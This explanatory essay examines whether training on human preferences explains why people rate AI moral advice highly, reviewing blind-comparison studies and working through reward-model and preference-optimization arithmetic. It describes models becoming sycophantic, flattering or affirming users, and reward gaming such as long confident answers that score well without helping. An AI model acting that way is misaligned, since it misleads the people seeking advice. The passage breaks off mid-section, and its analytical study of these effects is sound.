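# Does training on human feedback explain why people rate AI moral advice so highly?

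## The explanation and the training it refers to

Some people now ask language models such as ChatGPT for advice about moral problems in their own lives. When researchers hide the source of the advice, raters score the models' answers about as highly as answers from people, and sometimes a little higher. Developers train these models on human ratings, so a high score may mainly show that the training worked.

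In an early study, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023), Terwiesch and Meincke compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 with advice that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had published in "The Ethicist", his New York Times column. Raters found the two about equally useful. Terwiesch and Meincke listed as a limitation that GPT-4's strong ratings "might be a direct result of its training to maximize agreeableness". They reasoned that part of this training uses human feedback, which probably steers a model away from controversial statements. They did not test the idea, but suggested that future work evaluate "raw" models, without the human-feedback stage.

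One explanation, called the approval explanation here, is that models get high moral ratings because training on human preferences optimized them for rater approval. A cautious version still appears in *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on language models and online advice, which names human-feedback training as "one plausible contributor" to advice that validates, hedges and avoids harm.

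The explanation is more than a general suspicion because the studies closely resemble the training. In one arm of the Wharton experiment, raters read a dilemma with two pieces of advice side by side and picked the more useful one, which is almost exactly what people do when their judgments are used to train language models. GPT-4's only significant win came in that arm, among online participants, though MBA students and ethics experts doing the same task showed no clear preference. Terwiesch and Meincke also point out that averaging scores penalizes controversial advice. Two opinions that score 1 and 7 out of 7 average 4, below a safe opinion that scores 5, but the person facing the dilemma might gain more from the pair because a bad suggestion is easy to ignore.

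### From predicting text to giving advice

Training begins with pre-training, which uses an enormous quantity of text and no raters. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. As Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the learning signal comes from the text, so this stage doesn't need human labels. The result is a base model.

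A base model is trained on a great deal of moral discussion, from advice columns to forum arguments, but it continues text and does not reliably answer the person writing to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, was prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the Gregorian calendar. Given a letter to an advice columnist, such a model might produce a wise reply or a second letter from another reader.

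Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and continue the next-word training on them, so the model learns to imitate the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, most of them from human writers. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them from other finished models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o had already been trained on preferences, so a new model that imitates its answers can pick up a manner that raters like before any rater has compared the new model's own answers.

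Preference training comes next. According to the approval explanation, this stage is why people rate the advice so highly. People read two answers to the same request and say which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The assistant then writes many answers, and developers adjust it toward the ones that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves. SFT trains the model to copy an answer word by word, while preference training works on whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid. Lambert credits SFT with the basic ability to respond to a question, and RLHF with the warm, engaging manner that users now expect. This is a practitioner's summary that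 nobody measured on moral advice, but it is consistent with the approval explanation, which requires that manner to come from preference training.

The newest training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses no human raters. A program checks the output, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and training reinforces whatever passes. No program can check whether a woman ought to forgive her father, so this stage does not grade moral advice directly. It is also not always the last stage. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, finished with a round that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. The Wharton study used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, before the method had its present name.

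Developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage. By comparing checkpoints, a researcher can find out which stage introduced a trait. Outsiders mostly cannot do this for the best-known assistants, because the developers have not released the full details of the training, which now runs through many rounds and sometimes merges separately trained specialist versions.

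### One comparison and what it teaches

In an invented example of a preference pair, a man writes that his sister wants him to tell an employer that she managed his team for two years. She never did, but she badly needs the job, and he has already said yes. He asks whether it would be wrong to go through with it, and the rater sees two answers.

> Answer A: Yes, it would be wrong. The employer will rely on what you say, and another applicant may lose the job because of it. Tell your sister today that you can't claim she managed your team, and offer to write honestly about the work you have seen her do.

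> Answer B: It's clear how much you care about your sister, and this is a hard position. Loyalty matters, and so does honesty toward the employer. You might look for wording that supports her without saying anything you're uncomfortable with. I hope you'll go easy on yourself, whatever you decide.

Besides the request and the answers, the screen has a way to mark a preference, often a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The rater follows the developer's written instructions, does not know the brother or the sister, and will never hear how things turned out. If the rater marks B as slightly better, training usually discards the "slightly". In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred.

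Training then makes answers like B more probable for requests like this one, and answers like A less probable. The data do not record why the rater chose B. The rater may have liked the kind opening, the mention of both sides, or the absence of a verdict against the man, and a single pair is not enough to tell which of these mattered. Over many thousands of pairs, training reinforces whatever the winning answers tend to share.

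B need not be good advice, either. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Another rater could have picked A for its clear verdict and practical suggestion, and the same procedure would then have taught candor. The approval explanation therefore depends on what raters prefer, which the procedure does not determine.

It also matters who does the rating. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user when the case calls for correction, should appeal most to the user. The brother may well like B, but a stranger has less reason to. Lambert lists as unresolved the question of whether the person who wrote a request should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. He traces the question to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In most moral-advice studies, raters score advice meant for somebody else, although Terwiesch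 and Meincke asked theirs to imagine facing the dilemma themselves. Flattery can therefore explain the scores only if it also appeals to people it wasn't meant for.

### Goodhart's law

A call center manager notices that the best staff finish calls quickly, and starts paying a bonus for short calls. At first the staff chat less and customers get help sooner. Then some of the staff start hanging up on difficult calls. Average call length keeps falling, but the manager can no longer use it to tell who is helping customers.

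Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This loss of usefulness is called a Goodhart effect. In preference training, the measure is the rater's choice or a reward model's prediction of that choice. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident-sounding answers that scored well without being more helpful, and early chat models that hedged, pandered and apologized too much.

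Goodhart's law does not prove the approval explanation, though. In the call center, chasing the target improved the service for a while. RLHF can follow the same curve, with quality rising along with the reward score and then falling while the score keeps climbing. Anyone who applies the law to moral advice has to show that the quality of the models' moral advice in particular has passed its peak. Both sides agree that developers optimized for approval, but that does not show that the quality of the advice has started to fall.

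### Four explanations of a high rating

At least four things could produce the ratings:

1. The advice is better, and raters notice.
2. Preference training taught the model to write answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are better.
3. The model acquired the same manner earlier, from pre-training or from the examples in SFT.
4. The human advice was weak, or its presentation was worse.

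In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), raters compared short explanations of why an act was or was not wrong. They rated GPT-4's explanations above the human ones on intelligence, rationality and trustworthiness, but level with them on compassion. If training had simply made the model agreeable, one would expect an advantage on compassion, so the result slightly favors the idea that raters noticed superior reasoning. The support is weak because the raters were reading about acts such as an armed robbery, with no troubled advice seeker to comfort.

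The same study shows how the choice of human writers can affect a comparison. The human answers came from undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. The researchers favored the humans by choosing highly rated answers from a pool of 68 students while taking GPT-4's first attempt each time. But GPT-4's texts were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, and even the best answers from an introductory class fall short of a professional's. Weak human competition cannot fully explain the ratings, because Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above Appiah's column. Still, as Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge, a newspaper column differs from advice in real life.

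They also mention, in the same paragraph as the agreeableness worry, that GPT-4's training data very probably included Appiah's earlier work, which could help explain why its scores and style came close to his. This explanation requires only a model trained on many good advice columns and, in this experiment, a prompt that included one of Appiah's replies as an example of style, so it doesn't depend on training with raters' approval.

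Some other evidence points to pre-training. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) cites a finding by Schramowski and colleagues that the internal representations of models such as GPT-3 line up with human judgments of what is socially acceptable. The paper presents this as a result of RLHF, but the original GPT-3 had no preference training, so pre-training explains the finding at least as well. Still, a model can represent a norm without writing advice that people like.

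*Recognition Without Authorization* cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which different models agreed little about everyday dilemmas. If preference training had taught them all the same approved verdict on each dilemma, they should have agreed more. The approval explanation therefore looks more plausible if it is about a shared manner, such as the kind opening and the two-sided survey in answer B, than if it is about shared conclusions.

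Training and quality can both explain the high ratings. Suppose raters prefer advice that gives its reasons, and such advice really is better. Training on their preferences then makes the advice both better and more highly rated. So the approval explanation does not imply that the advice is bad, but it does weaken the inference from high ratings to good advice. If training would have produced high ratings whether the advice was good or bad, the ratings are not evidence of its quality.

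The test that Terwiesch and Meincke proposed, rating models that never received human feedback, would help separate the effects of human approval from those of earlier training, but it is harder to run than it sounds. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions and found averages of 73.7% and 74.0%. This suggests that the knowledge came from pre-training, but multiple-choice scores don't measure how a model words its answers. OpenAI found it difficult to compare the two versions fairly on questions that call for a written answer, because its way of collecting answers probably favored a model that follows instructions.

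A base model could be rated below Appiah for reasons unrelated to agreeableness, such as starting to write another reader's letter partway through its answer. It is fairer to compare an SFT checkpoint with the preference-trained checkpoint of the same model, since both can answer a letter. Even this comparison can understate the effect of preference training if the SFT examples came from an assistant that was already preference-trained, because those answers would have some of the style that raters preferred.

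## How large the models' advantage is, and over whom

How far the models lead in blind comparisons depends on whose answers theirs are compared with and on the kind of moral question. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI models from 2022 to 2024, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Researchers have reported the models' advantage in several statistics, which makes its size easy to misjudge. A win rate gives a common scale. It is the share of paired comparisons in which raters choose a given source's answer, so 50% means no advantage.

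### Against ordinary people

The most impressive-sounding figure comes from Aharoni and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with philosophy students. Their 286 American raters read ten pairs of short explanations and answered ten questions about each pair, such as which writer seemed more trustworthy, with the option of choosing neither. The researchers did not mention AI at this stage, and only seven raters guessed that a machine had written some of the texts. Overall, raters preferred GPT-4, with an effect size of r = 0.64, which is large by the usual conventions.

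This r is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of raters, so it reflects how consistently raters favored GPT-4 more than how strongly they favored it. The median overall score was only 1.4 on a scale from −10 (the student won every pair) to 10 (GPT-4 won every pair), which is a win rate of about 57% if a tie counts as half a win. GPT-4's win rate was highest for intelligence, at about 65%, and was about 60% when raters said which explanation they agreed with.

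Five of the ten acts, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, broke a social convention, and the other five, such as shooting a dog, did harm. GPT-4's lead was larger on the harmful acts. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the lead to style.

Dillion and colleagues used a broader comparison group in the first of their two studies. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* that raters found explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4o, more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations by other people. The differences were small.

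*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral reasoning into five tasks. Six models and 22 laypeople read published moral cases, picked out the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4o beat the laypeople on four of the five tasks, and no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task.

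The margins were modest here too. GPT-4o had the largest lead of the six models at picking out the relevant features, with an estimated win rate of about 58% over the lay answers. The researchers chose the best lay answer for each case, much as Aharoni and colleagues did with their students, so the models' lead over a typical person was probably larger.

### Against advice columnists

The widest margin in any of the blind studies is over professional advice columnists. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took five letters from each of ten newspaper and online columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. About 400 people each read one letter with the columnist's and GPT-4's replies. They found GPT-4's reply more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

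GPT-4's replies averaged 281 words and the columnist's 142, so Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with new participants and told GPT-4 to keep to the columnist's length. Participants still preferred GPT-4's replies. The test statistics imply that about 73% thought GPT-4's reply was better and about 69% thought it more empathetic.

GPT-4 came across as more empathetic in Howe's study, where the letters came from people with troubles of their own, but it had no such lead over the students on compassion. This difference matters for the approval explanation because a learned skill at comforting people would produce it, but so would a real understanding of what the letter writers needed.

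The margin is much narrower against Kwame Anthony Appiah alone. In the second study by Dillion and colleagues, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Appiah's column. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, with no significant difference on nuance. Although the lead was slight, Dillion and colleagues concluded that such models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Scientific American quoted this conclusion alongside a call for caution from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

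In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) published the 2023 Wharton data as the pilot for a larger experiment. They used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, all dating from after the release of the GPT-4 version they tested, so the model could not have memorized his answers. They point out that GPT-4o's training data at least partly overlapped in time with the letters Dillion and colleagues used.

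In the pilot, some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which was not a detectable difference (95% confidence interval -0.26 to 0.48). In the side-by-side arm, online participants chose GPT-4's advice 60% of the time, MBA students 51% and ethics experts 55%. The pooled figure of 57% and the online participants' 60% were statistically significant.

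The main experiment repeated the blind choice with 212 new online participants, who judged five dilemmas each. GPT-4's win rate was 53.7%, down from 60% among similar people in the pilot. Even this small lead might disappear with other dilemmas. There were only twenty, and results varied widely between them, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points by a rough calculation, nearly as large as GPT-4's lead over 50%.

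GPT-4's margin shrinks when the human writer is very good. When raters said whether they agreed more with GPT-4 or with a philosophy student, GPT-4 won about 60% of the time. It won about 54% of the time against Appiah in the largest blind test. But the writer's skill cannot fully explain the margin, because GPT-4 did best against professional columnists, who surely give better advice than first-year students.

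The two studies differ in the columnists' task and in GPT-4's prompt. Most of the columnists in Howe and colleagues' study write short replies that have to entertain a general readership as well as inform it. Howe and colleagues let GPT-4 answer in its default style, but the Wharton team gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to keep the style consistent. If raters like GPT-4's default style, making it write like Appiah would remove part of its advantage. That would fit the approval explanation, but nobody has compared the two prompts on the same letters.

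### Where the lead disappears

People have the advantage on some moral questions. Meincke and colleagues compared how often participants chose AI before seeing any advice with how often other participants chose it after reading both the human and the AI advice, with the sources labeled. Reading the advice generally made people more likely to choose AI. On four of the twenty dilemmas, though, it made them less likely to, by more than sampling error would explain.

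These four letters were less emotional than the rest. One was about moving someone's unattended beach gear, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah told the writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. If the approval explanation is that raters reward soft, noncommittal answers, it fits these letters somewhat poorly, because raters seem to have wanted a verdict. It fits better if raters want comfort when a letter is about infidelity and directions when it is about beach gear. With only four letters, singled out after the results were in, we cannot tell which version is right.

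A second experiment by Kilov and colleagues produced a clearer reversal. They suspected that published moral cases make the task too easy, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that point to the moral issue. The cases may also have been in the models' training data. So the researchers removed morally loaded words from twelve unpublished stories, left in irrelevant details, and repeated the comparison with the same six models, new lay answers and 586 new raters.

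Three of the models now did significantly worse than the laypeople at picking out what mattered morally, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that had beaten the laypeople on the published cases, fell to a win rate of about 41%. The models and the laypeople did equally well at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the approval explanation. The models had the same training in both experiments and presumably wrote in a similar style. If that style were enough to win raters over, it should have worked on the new stories too. Raters seem to have noticed the content of the answers, at least when an answer missed the point of the story. The test is imperfect, because the lay answers were also new and most raters now lived in Britain instead of North America. The five-part format also left little room for the warmth that a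 letter of advice allows.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that the preference can change direction with the stakes. They tested two GPT-3.5 models, both older than GPT-4, and first reported the results in a 2024 preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*. Raters saw a question, a yes-or-no answer and a reason for it, written by a person or by a model. On everyday questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, raters agreed more with people (d = 0.58, a medium-sized difference). On dilemmas about harming someone at a distance, such as by diverting a runaway boxcar, they had no preference. On dilemmas about harming someone personally, such as by pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models (d = 0.49).

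Much of the models' lead on the personal dilemmas may come from their verdicts. Half of the agreement score depended on the yes-or-no answer, and the newer model, davinci-003, refused to sacrifice one person for several more often than the human participants did. Most people also reject such sacrifices, so a model that always refuses will get a lot of agreement even if its reasons are weak. Garcia and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned the newer model toward socially accepted answers. Its lead on these dilemmas was significant (d = 0.67) and the older model's was not (d = 0.31). This fits their suspicion but doesn't show that the two models differed.

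The table brings together the blind comparisons that used GPT-4 or later models.

| Study | Model | Human answers | Raters | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Best of 68 philosophy undergraduates | 286 US adults | Win rate about 57% overall, 65% on intelligence, 50% on compassion |
| Kilov and colleagues, published cases | Six models | Best of 22 laypeople | 590 laypeople | Up to 58% on picking out what matters; no model significantly below 50% |
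| Kilov and colleagues, new cases | Same six models | Best of 22 other laypeople | 586 laypeople | Down to 41% on picking out what matters; no model significantly above 50% |
| Howe and colleagues, equal length | GPT-4 | Ten advice columns | 400 laypeople | About 73% on which reply is better |
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | Appiah | 900 laypeople | Slightly higher ratings, level on nuance |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | GPT-4 | Appiah | Laypeople, MBA students, ethics experts | 60%, 51% and 55% on which advice is more useful |
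| Meincke and colleagues, main study | GPT-4 | Appiah | 212 laypeople | 53.7% on which advice is more useful |

### Lay and expert raters

Laypeople gave most of these ratings, and they might miss flaws that an ethicist would catch. The main check on this is the Wharton panel of seventeen experts, drawn from a group of thirteen academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that this panel was "probably the gold standard" and that its members thought the AI's advice was very good.

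The experts rated both sources well, at a little under 5 out of 7 on average. But only eleven of them made side-by-side choices, and the confidence interval around their 55% runs from about 34% to 75%. That rules out an overwhelming preference for Appiah, though it can't show whether experts like GPT-4's advice as much as laypeople do.

Comparing experts with ordinary raters would help test the approval explanation. If training taught GPT-4 to please ordinary raters in particular, people who think about ethics for a living should be less impressed by it. The experts' figure is below the online participants' 60% but above the MBA students' 51%, and with so few experts neither gap means much.

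For their experiment with new stories, Kilov and colleagues recruited twelve professional philosophers to write answers for laypeople to judge. They used the best answer for each story, giving extra weight to philosophical depth. Lay raters did not score the philosophers' answers above other laypeople's on any of the five tasks.

Training in moral philosophy may not help with stories of this kind, or it may help in ways that lay raters can't see. If lay raters can't see the difference, a high rating from them would be weak evidence of moral skill, whoever wrote the answer. A model trained on lay preferences would also receive little reward for the qualities that distinguish an expert's answer from a good amateur's.

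In neighboring fields, larger expert panels have favored the models. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* compared GPT-4 with the experts who write a psychological advice column in a Swedish newspaper. Mental health clinicians who did not know who had written each answer rated GPT-4's advice as good as the experts' or better. Psychological advice has an evidence base that moral advice lacks, so the clinicians had firmer grounds for their ratings than an ethicist would. Still, their ratings make it harder to argue that only untrained readers like what these models write.

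### When raters know the source

People who haven't yet seen any advice mostly want it from a person. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 participants in three groups read Appiah's dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether they would prefer to hear from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labeled and chose the AI's 46.8% of the time. The third group read both without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

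The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to a change in the question's wording, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The group without advice said whom they would rather consult, while the group that saw the advice said which text was more useful to the letter writer. Somebody could find GPT-4's text more useful and still prefer to take a marital problem to a person. The rise also fits Meincke and colleagues' hypothesis that people change their minds once they see how good the advice is.

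Howe's participants favored GPT-4's replies by a wide margin, yet 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second then said they would want a human to answer a question of their own. They could not tell which reply the computer had written, so they did not know they had just preferred it.

The fall from 53.7% to 46.8% is the better measure of a label's effect, because both groups read the same texts and answered the same question, and who saw the labels was decided at random. Knowing the source lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points, turning a narrow lead into a narrow deficit. Usefulness ratings moved the same way. With labels, Appiah scored 0.28 points higher out of seven, and without them the two did not differ significantly.

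Other experiments found a difference in the same direction. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated ChatGPT's advice above their own, but only if they did not know that ChatGPT had written it. The clinicians who read the Swedish column gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to whatever they believed an expert had written, although they could not tell the two sources apart.

Garcia and colleagues asked raters to guess the source of each answer, with a small bonus for every correct guess. Raters agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, whether or not the guess was correct. Garcia and colleagues call this a bias against AI. But the study did not assign these beliefs at random, so disagreeing with an answer could also have led raters to attribute it to AI. A rater who thinks an answer is heartless, for example, may conclude that a machine wrote it.

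In preference training, both answers in a pair usually come from models, so a dislike of machines favors neither. Blind studies also remove the effect of that dislike, and models do better in them than in labeled studies. Blind ratings are therefore the right ones to use when looking for the effects of preference training, but they overstate how much people will like the same advice when they know a model wrote it.

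### Newer models and live conversations

The most recent model in these comparisons did well even when people knew it was an AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a fellow participant, and the researchers truthfully told everyone which they were talking to. The advice seekers rated the advice themselves.

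Participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 as more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92) and its advice as higher in quality (d = 0.89). With a difference that large, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would rate the advice they received higher than a randomly chosen person from the human group about 74% of the time. However, the human advisors were weak competition. They were other paid participants with no special knowledge, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the model's 525. Although they were labeled as human, only 64% of their partners believed it. The main differences in ratings remained when the researchers looked only at those who did.

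Participants also found the model more sycophantic than the human advisors (d = 0.63), meaning in this study that its advice matched and reassured their first opinion. An AI grader that read the chats classified 87% of the model's conversations as affirming what the participant planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisors'.

This is weaker evidence for the approval explanation than it looks. Among people who talked to the model, those who found it more sycophantic rated its advice only slightly higher (r = 0.25, or about 6% of the variation in those ratings). The model also shared more facts about the charity and gave reasons for its suggestions much more often than the human advisors did, which may have raised its ratings.

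ChatGPT-5.5 suggested much smaller donations in conversation than it chose itself, which makes it harder to argue that it was simply giving its own best judgment. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to it directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it proposed an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors proposed. Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble the people it was advising by accommodating their point of view. Donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the model, those who talked to a person and those who talked to nobody.

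A more capable model does not necessarily earn higher ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters judged replies to 50 Reddit posts asking for advice on well-being. They preferred both GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 to the most popular human comments, even though they often recognized the models' replies as machine-written. But they rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every dimension, with sycophancy as the exception. If ratings depended mainly on reasoning ability, GPT-5 should have scored higher. This suggests that raters like something about these models besides how well they reason, at least when the advice is about well-being.

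## How a slight preference among raters becomes a habit of the model

Most of the models' leads in the blind studies are small, and raters' preferences during training are often small too. Preference training can still turn a mild preference into something the model does almost every time.

### From choices to rewards

Training a reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a single number, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

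P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of two answers to the same request, and exp is the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances.

In reply to the letter from the man whose sister wants a false reference, answer A told him that giving one would be wrong, while answer B was kind and gave no verdict. If 60% of raters prefer B, the odds in its favor are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

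Developers have to estimate these rewards from raters' choices. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a request and an answer. For each pair of answers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Training minimizes the average loss. If 60 of 100 raters chose B, equal rewards give an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 0.41 in B's favor lowers it to 0.673, the minimum. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.927, because the reward model then gives far too low a probability to A, which 40 raters chose.

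Real preference data usually include a few verdicts on each of many pairs, rather than 100 verdicts on the same pair, so the reward model has to generalize. It can learn the value of a kind opening from thousands of unrelated requests, but it has very few examples of how a false reference affects other job applicants.

Collecting more data does not remove a preference that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that quirks that differ from rater to rater tend to average out, but a bias shared by many raters survives averaging and enters the reward. They apply this to raters worn down by distressing work, a hypothesis they have not yet tested. The reasoning applies just as well to a shared liking for warmth.

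### From rewards to behavior

Developers then train the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The starting model is usually the SFT checkpoint. The divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the average, over the answers the trained model now writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

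The problem has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. If we call the distribution on the right the target, some algebra shows that any model's result on the training objective equals a constant minus β times its divergence from the target. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best possible model matches the target exactly.

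Suppose the starting model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and β is 0.1. B's reward is 0.41 higher, so training multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, and the trained model gives B about 98% of the time. Moving from 50% to 98% adds 0.196 to the expected reward and 0.061 to the penalty. Going to 100% would add another 0.007 to the reward but another 0.009 to the penalty, so the reward minus the penalty is highest at about 98%.

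The result depends heavily on β. This table shows how often the trained model gives B, again starting from an even split.

| Raters who prefer B | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarizing text. Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. With no penalty (β = 0), the model would always give the answer that 51% of raters prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They argue that the distortion comes from the training objective, so even a perfect reward model would not remove it. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues' finding that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant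 opinion.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote answers like B 10% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 87%. If it wrote them once in ten thousand times, they would still make up less than 1% of its answers afterward. Preference training in this idealized form makes answers more frequent only if the starting model could already write them. So the approval explanation is partly compatible with the idea that the model got its manner from pre-training or SFT. The model may have learned the manner in those earlier stages and come to use it almost constantly because of preference training.

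A trained model can show a habit in 98% of its answers and still win far fewer than 98% of its comparisons. Against a writer who always gives answers like A, it would win about 60%, because only 60% of raters prefer B. Against its own starting model, which already gave B half the time, it would win about 55%. GPT-4's win rates against Appiah, between 51% and 60% depending on the raters, are therefore no evidence against the approval explanation, but they don't support it either, since a slightly better adviser could get the same results.

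DPO has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model, so the 60-to-98 arithmetic applies to it too. If the best model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), we can calculate an answer's reward from the change in its probability, apart from a constant that is the same for both answers and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the assistant's own probabilities into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the largest adjustments where the model has ranked the pair wrongly.

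### How far real training departs from the arithmetic

The example has two possible answers, but a real model can write an enormous number. The same calculation would work for gentle and candid answers as groups if every answer in a group had the same reward, but in practice rewards vary within each group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under mild optimization, a trait becomes more common if the starting model's answers with the trait have a higher average reward than those without it. They also prove that under strong optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome instead.

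Agreeable answers can therefore win most comparisons and still become rarer in training. Suppose they win 55% of the time in nine matchups out of ten, but lose 99 to 1 in the tenth because the flattery there is outrageous. The average reward gap is then negative, and mild training makes agreeable answers rarer. A model could lose its crude flattery this way. When Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions, the reward gap correctly predicted whether picking the highest-scoring answers would increase or decrease sycophancy.

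The calculation also assumes that the reward model matches raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Developers may stop earlier, as Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI does, which would leave the habit weaker than 98%. But falling short of the optimum can also make matters worse. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when β is small and the model cannot represent the exact solution, training tends to collapse onto a few answers. That analysis covers rewards for right and wrong answers, so applying it to raters' preferences is a guess.

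β = 0.1 also may not describe the models in the moral-advice studies. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The 98% figure shows how strongly this kind of training can amplify a preference, but it is not an estimate for any particular assistant.

The 60% is also an assumption. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that raters agreed 76% of the time in early OpenAI work and 63% of the time in Anthropic's. Two independent raters would agree 52% of the time on a pair of answers that splits people 60 to 40. If every pair split people in the same proportion, 63% agreement would mean a split of about 75 to 25. Preferences in training data are therefore often stronger than in the example. But these rates cover all sorts of requests, including some where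 one answer is plainly wrong, so the preference for a kind opening alone may be much weaker.

### Moral quality and everything else that raters like

If 60% of raters prefer the wiser answer, the same arithmetic makes the model wise nearly all the time. The approval explanation needs a further claim, that much of the reward comes from something other than wisdom. Suppose the reward is a sum:

reward = moral quality + appeal

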